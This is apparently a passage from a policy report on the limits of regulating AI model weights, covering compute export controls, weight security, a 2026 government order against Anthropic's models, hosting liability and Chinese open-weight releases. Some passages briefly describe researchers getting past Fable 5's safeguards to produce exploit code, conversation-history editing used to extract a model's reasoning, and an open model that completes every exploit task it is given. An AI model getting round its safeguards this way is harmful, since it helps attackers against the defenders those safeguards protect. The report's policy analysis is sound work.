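Even if the three premises were true of every model, they would not prove that regulation is futile, because recalling models is only one possible aim of regulation. A government might also want to influence which models developers train next, what tests they run before a release, which companies may sell access, or who pays when a model does harm. It can pursue all of these aims while old copies stay in circulation.

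Several people who think that recall is hopeless still want some regulation. Howard considered it "pointless and ineffective" to try to control who has the models, and thought limits on computing power could not be enforced either. But he supported rules for high-risk applications such as medicine, and wanted companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to models only moves the security problem somewhere less visible, but it recommends safety tests before release and legal liability for companies that distribute open-weight models commercially. Coin Center wants to punish conduct, which is also a form of regulation.

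Rules on use are hard to enforce because officials often cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. Gladstein values local models because they let a dissident plan a protest without an AI company having a record to hand over. They give fraudsters the same privacy. Moody (2026) raises the problem for copyright in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*. As with file sharing, enforcement will probably work better against companies than against individuals.

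The weakness matters most where a single use could be catastrophic. Punishing someone after a biological attack would not undo the harm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites biological weapons when he disputes that openness favours defenders over attackers. The *Astral Codex Ten* essay is less pessimistic. It predicts that AI-assisted attacks would start small, and that the government would panic and ban open-weight models after the first deaths. A ban could stop new releases and close commercial services, but it would come too late for models already on people's disks, so it might not be enough if the dangerous model was already public.

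### Weights and Usenet articles

A Usenet article had its effect once somebody read it. The reader needed no special equipment afterwards, and any secret the article revealed stayed revealed. The same was true of the disc key of 2007 until the film industry changed its keys. A model, however, has to run each time somebody uses it, which requires electricity and expensive machines. It also goes out of date. LLaMA impressed people in 2023 by outperforming GPT-3, but few would choose it for serious work now. So a government that cannot recall a model may still affect how many people use it and how long it remains among the best available.

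One reply is that this difference is shrinking as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve. Muffett wrote that within two years of the LLaMA leak, people were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 computers for fun. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also says open-weight models are becoming easier to run, adapt and redistribute. But Gladstein, who wants this to be true, reported in November 2026 that running capable AI on a personal device was "still in the early stages", and that models small enough for a phone were too weak to act as the personal assistants activists need.

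Both can be right, because what people can run at home keeps improving while the strongest open-weight models keep growing. Kimi K3 has about 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA. Hardware requirements will therefore probably keep limiting who can run the newest models, but they will give less and less protection against any particular model that is already public.

Going out of date also doesn't make a released model less capable, only less attractive to businesses that could use a better one. If a model released this year could help someone break into a hospital's computers, it could still do so after better models appeared, unless the hospital had improved its security in the meantime.

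### Whether limits on weights are censorship

Muffett claims that because software is speech, "there is literally nothing which can be done" to restrict its spread. This confuses a legal claim with a practical one. Governments restrict plenty of speech, as China's filtering shows, and a file is just as easy to copy whether or not a court regards it as speech. Usenet would have carried a list of stolen passwords as readily as a political essay.

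The legal question still matters in practice in the United States because of the First Amendment. Programmers publish code partly to explain ideas to each other, and Coin Center notes that American law has long treated publishing it as protected speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) advised the government that it might have to tailor any limits on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall* (2025), an opinion article in The Hill, predicted a "robust First Amendment challenge" to bills in Congress aimed at keeping American AI out of China.

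The main argument against treating model weights as speech is that a model does things. Coin Center recommends a podcast on this problem and asks what the law should make of "code that does something". In 2001 an American federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights may have a weaker claim to be speech than that program had, since a programmer can read source code but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers. But if Muffett is right that a language model is a compressed copy of the world's text, banning one would be a bit like banning a library.

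Some opponents of AI regulation would rather not rely on free speech. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a July 2026 issue of a gun-rights newsletter, argues that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, fits AI better because it supports the idea that dangerous technology should be in many hands. This argument is frank about the danger, but it gives up considerable legal protection, because American governments can ban some kinds of weapon outright and have much less power to ban books.

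"Censorship" describes some limits on AI models better than others. A law that forbids a researcher to publish weights can fairly be called censorship. The word fits less well when a company declines to publish its own weights, because the company is keeping a trade secret. It also fits less well when a rule requires hospitals to test a model before using it to diagnose patients, because the rule doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model.

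## What governments and companies can still control

Nobody can recall weights that are already public. Governments and companies still have some control over a new model when a developer trains it, when the developer decides whether to publish it, and when somebody looks for machines to run it on.

### Training

Training a model takes far more compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) than running it afterwards. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is easier to restrict than data or algorithms, the other things a developer needs, because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and very few companies supply it. Officials can find a large data centre, stop a buyer from getting chips and count the chips a buyer has, but they cannot do the same with files.

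Even opponents of regulation accept this. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, is hostile to the paper and expresses suspicion that its authors want far too much control over researchers. But the essay agrees that restrictions on hardware are "by far the most feasible" kind.

Meta released the figures needed to work out how much computing it took to train Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from 2024. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. That works out to 9.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or roughly 26 million chip-hours, which is about 3,000 years on one chip or ten weeks on 16,000 chips. The finished weights, at half a byte per parameter, take up about 203 GB and fit on a portable disk.

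The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

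The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, the equivalent of roughly 760 of the Nvidia H100 chips that Meta used. Repeating the Llama training run with that many chips would take about four years. A company cannot avoid the limit just by spreading its chips over several buildings, because the rule counts data centres that work together as one. The same rule abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Little changed in practice, because the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the package containing that category, but the published rules now focus on chips rather than model weights.

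There are signs that the chip controls are hurting Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027. These predictions date from a week after the rule began, so they are better evidence of what the companies fear than of what the rule has done. But Moonshot was already short of compute before the rule began. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers in July because it could not keep up with demand.

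Z.ai is also the best evidence on the other side. It reportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*). On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which Z.ai says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is right, a Chinese developer can get more out of the chips it has. But American developers can use similar methods on many more chips, so greater efficiency helps China reach a given level of ability more than it helps China catch up.

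Smuggling also weakens the controls, though it is hard to know by how much. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. To supply a leading developer, smugglers have to move thousands of chips to one place, which is much harder than sending a file. The US has also been inconsistent, making licences easier to get in January 2026 for some chips going to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. On this evidence, chip controls can delay Chinese models by some months but are unlikely to prevent them.

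### Keeping weights secure

The chokepoint for a closed model is the developer's own computers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the security report that Muffett called pointless, lists 38 ways attackers might steal weights and describes five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to hold off the most capable governments. RAND and Muffett agree that a stolen file cannot be taken back, but disagree about whether delaying the theft is worth the trouble.

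*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers have anything similar. Stealing a closed model would give attackers that capability immediately, so good security preserves several months for defenders to prepare.

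Developers can also make distillation harder, since a rival needs the closed model's answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a method of extracting the model's reasoning. One of The Business Times' sources blames safeguards of this kind for part of Z.ai's delay.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

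On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of trusted organisations defending their systems against hackers. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to switch off both models for everyone.

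The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the government most likely relied on a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop chips going to particular Chinese buyers, but never for anything this broad.

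Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including a Chinese one, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others could check. The company then trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

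On 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again (TheZvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Secretary confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its future models.

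The order worked, in the sense that one letter was enough to shut off a model worldwide in an evening. Nobody outside Anthropic had the weights, so users could not repost them as Digg's users had reposted the disc key, and could only switch to another model.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that "an export control only works on something that lives in one place" and that the abilities of Mythos no longer did. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he pointed to two Chinese open-weight models released the same week, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but conceded that they did not prove parity with Mythos.

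The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at the time, but rated its hacking ability as similar to that of a Claude model from February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test in which models try to exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, well behind the 57.2% scored by Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. The two were almost equal on school-level mathematics competitions, so the size of the gap depends a great deal on the task.

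Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a month later but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

These comparisons favour the closed models in one respect, because the testers turned off some of the American models' safeguards to see what they could do at their best. A criminal using Fable 5 would have had to get past those safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its willingness to help. A weaker model that always helps may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses. Krikorian's argument is therefore a fairly good criticism of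 the restrictions on Fable 5, but it is less convincing for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and no open-weight equal.

The order may also have encouraged people to find alternatives to American models. Andrew Ng, who used to lead a Google AI team, thought that other countries would invest more in open models after seeing how quickly Washington could cut them off. He admitted in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) that they might not succeed, because training a leading model is difficult. The technology analyst Benedict Evans asked how anyone could build a company on a model that "could be turned off tomorrow". Evans (2026) also mentioned a black market in China for access to Western models, so even a closed model's developer does not always know who is using it.

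### Hosting and business use

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. American officials considered measures against the companies that might host or use the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) lists the main proposals, which included an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and the addition of Moonshot to the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that American companies need a licence to supply. The Treasury Secretary also said that sanctions were "on the table". According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials also discussed security warnings and limits on government purchases, which would discourage businesses from using Chinese models without banning them.

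Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some of them had money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run such models.

According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation or imposed a general ban. Sharma writes that all the restrictions Congress has passed apply to the government's own purchasing. One ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. She doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

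Diplomatic concerns also held the government back. In June an official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration delayed to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

A listing might not have done much to stop the models from spreading anyway. The US had already put Z.ai on the Entity List, yet its GLM-5.2 model became popular in America, and CAISI downloaded the copy it tested from Hugging Face. The list mainly limits what American companies can send to a firm, and downloading free weights doesn't involve sending the firm anything.

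Making hosts liable would probably have a much larger effect. The American cloud companies that rent out machines for large models would have strong reasons to drop Chinese models quickly, much as Yahoo gave in to the French court. Moonshot itself relies on hosts being visible, since its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it.

But a rule that stops American hospitals and banks from using a model does not stop a fraudster from using a host in another country. The price is unlikely to deter him. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Liability for hosts could largely keep American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers. It would do much less to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, and lawful users would bear most of the burden.

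### The decision to publish

A developer can also withhold its weights. Alibaba did this in 2026 with the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, which it offered only as a service. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the reason was commercial, since Alibaba has a large cloud business and wants customers to use it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba then went back to publishing the weights of its top model with Qwen 3.8. The company now asks outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

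China's government could make this decision for all its companies. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster notes that Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. According to Sharma, officials are reportedly considering export controls on the weights of the most advanced Chinese models.

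Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing act, because the authorities already watch the platforms a dissident would need to reach people. He thinks officials would more plausibly act after a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials may also expect any disaster to happen in America first, which would give them time to react.

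Such a decision would matter well beyond China, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and American developers keep most of their best models closed. Users who rely on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as alternatives to one another are in the same position as the Usenet node whose three feeds all came through one gateway, since Beijing could cut off new versions of all four at once.

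American chip controls may be making Chinese companies more willing to publish their models' weights. Webster notes that a developer with too few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those users on their own machines. The controls could therefore increase the supply of Chinese open-weight models, which Washington also wants to limit.

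### Getting round the law

Large companies can also arrange their business so that a rule does not apply to them, which is the kind of routing around that Julie Cohen's version of Gilmore's saying describes. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, the paper that opens with her line, uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the border between avoiding a law legally and evading it illegally. It divides the possible ways round the European Union's AI Act into three tiers:

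1. A company can try to stay outside the Act altogether, for instance by keeping a product off the European market or arguing that it is not an AI system.
2. A company that the Act does cover can look for an exemption, such as the one for scientific research.
3. A company without an exemption can try to stay out of the categories with the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many, but another developer could stop just short of the line.

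The paper lists weaknesses that companies could exploit, so it cannot show how many companies will do so. But Chinese developers who could not buy American chips had already done something similar by renting them abroad. Morrison Foerster considers it debatable whether this broke the rules at the time.

This kind of routing around needs lawyers and a favourable legal definition, and it stops working if the definition changes. Legislators can lower a threshold or narrow an exemption, and the company, which is still under their jurisdiction, has to adjust. They may be slow to act, as the American rule on rented chips came four years after the first controls on selling them.
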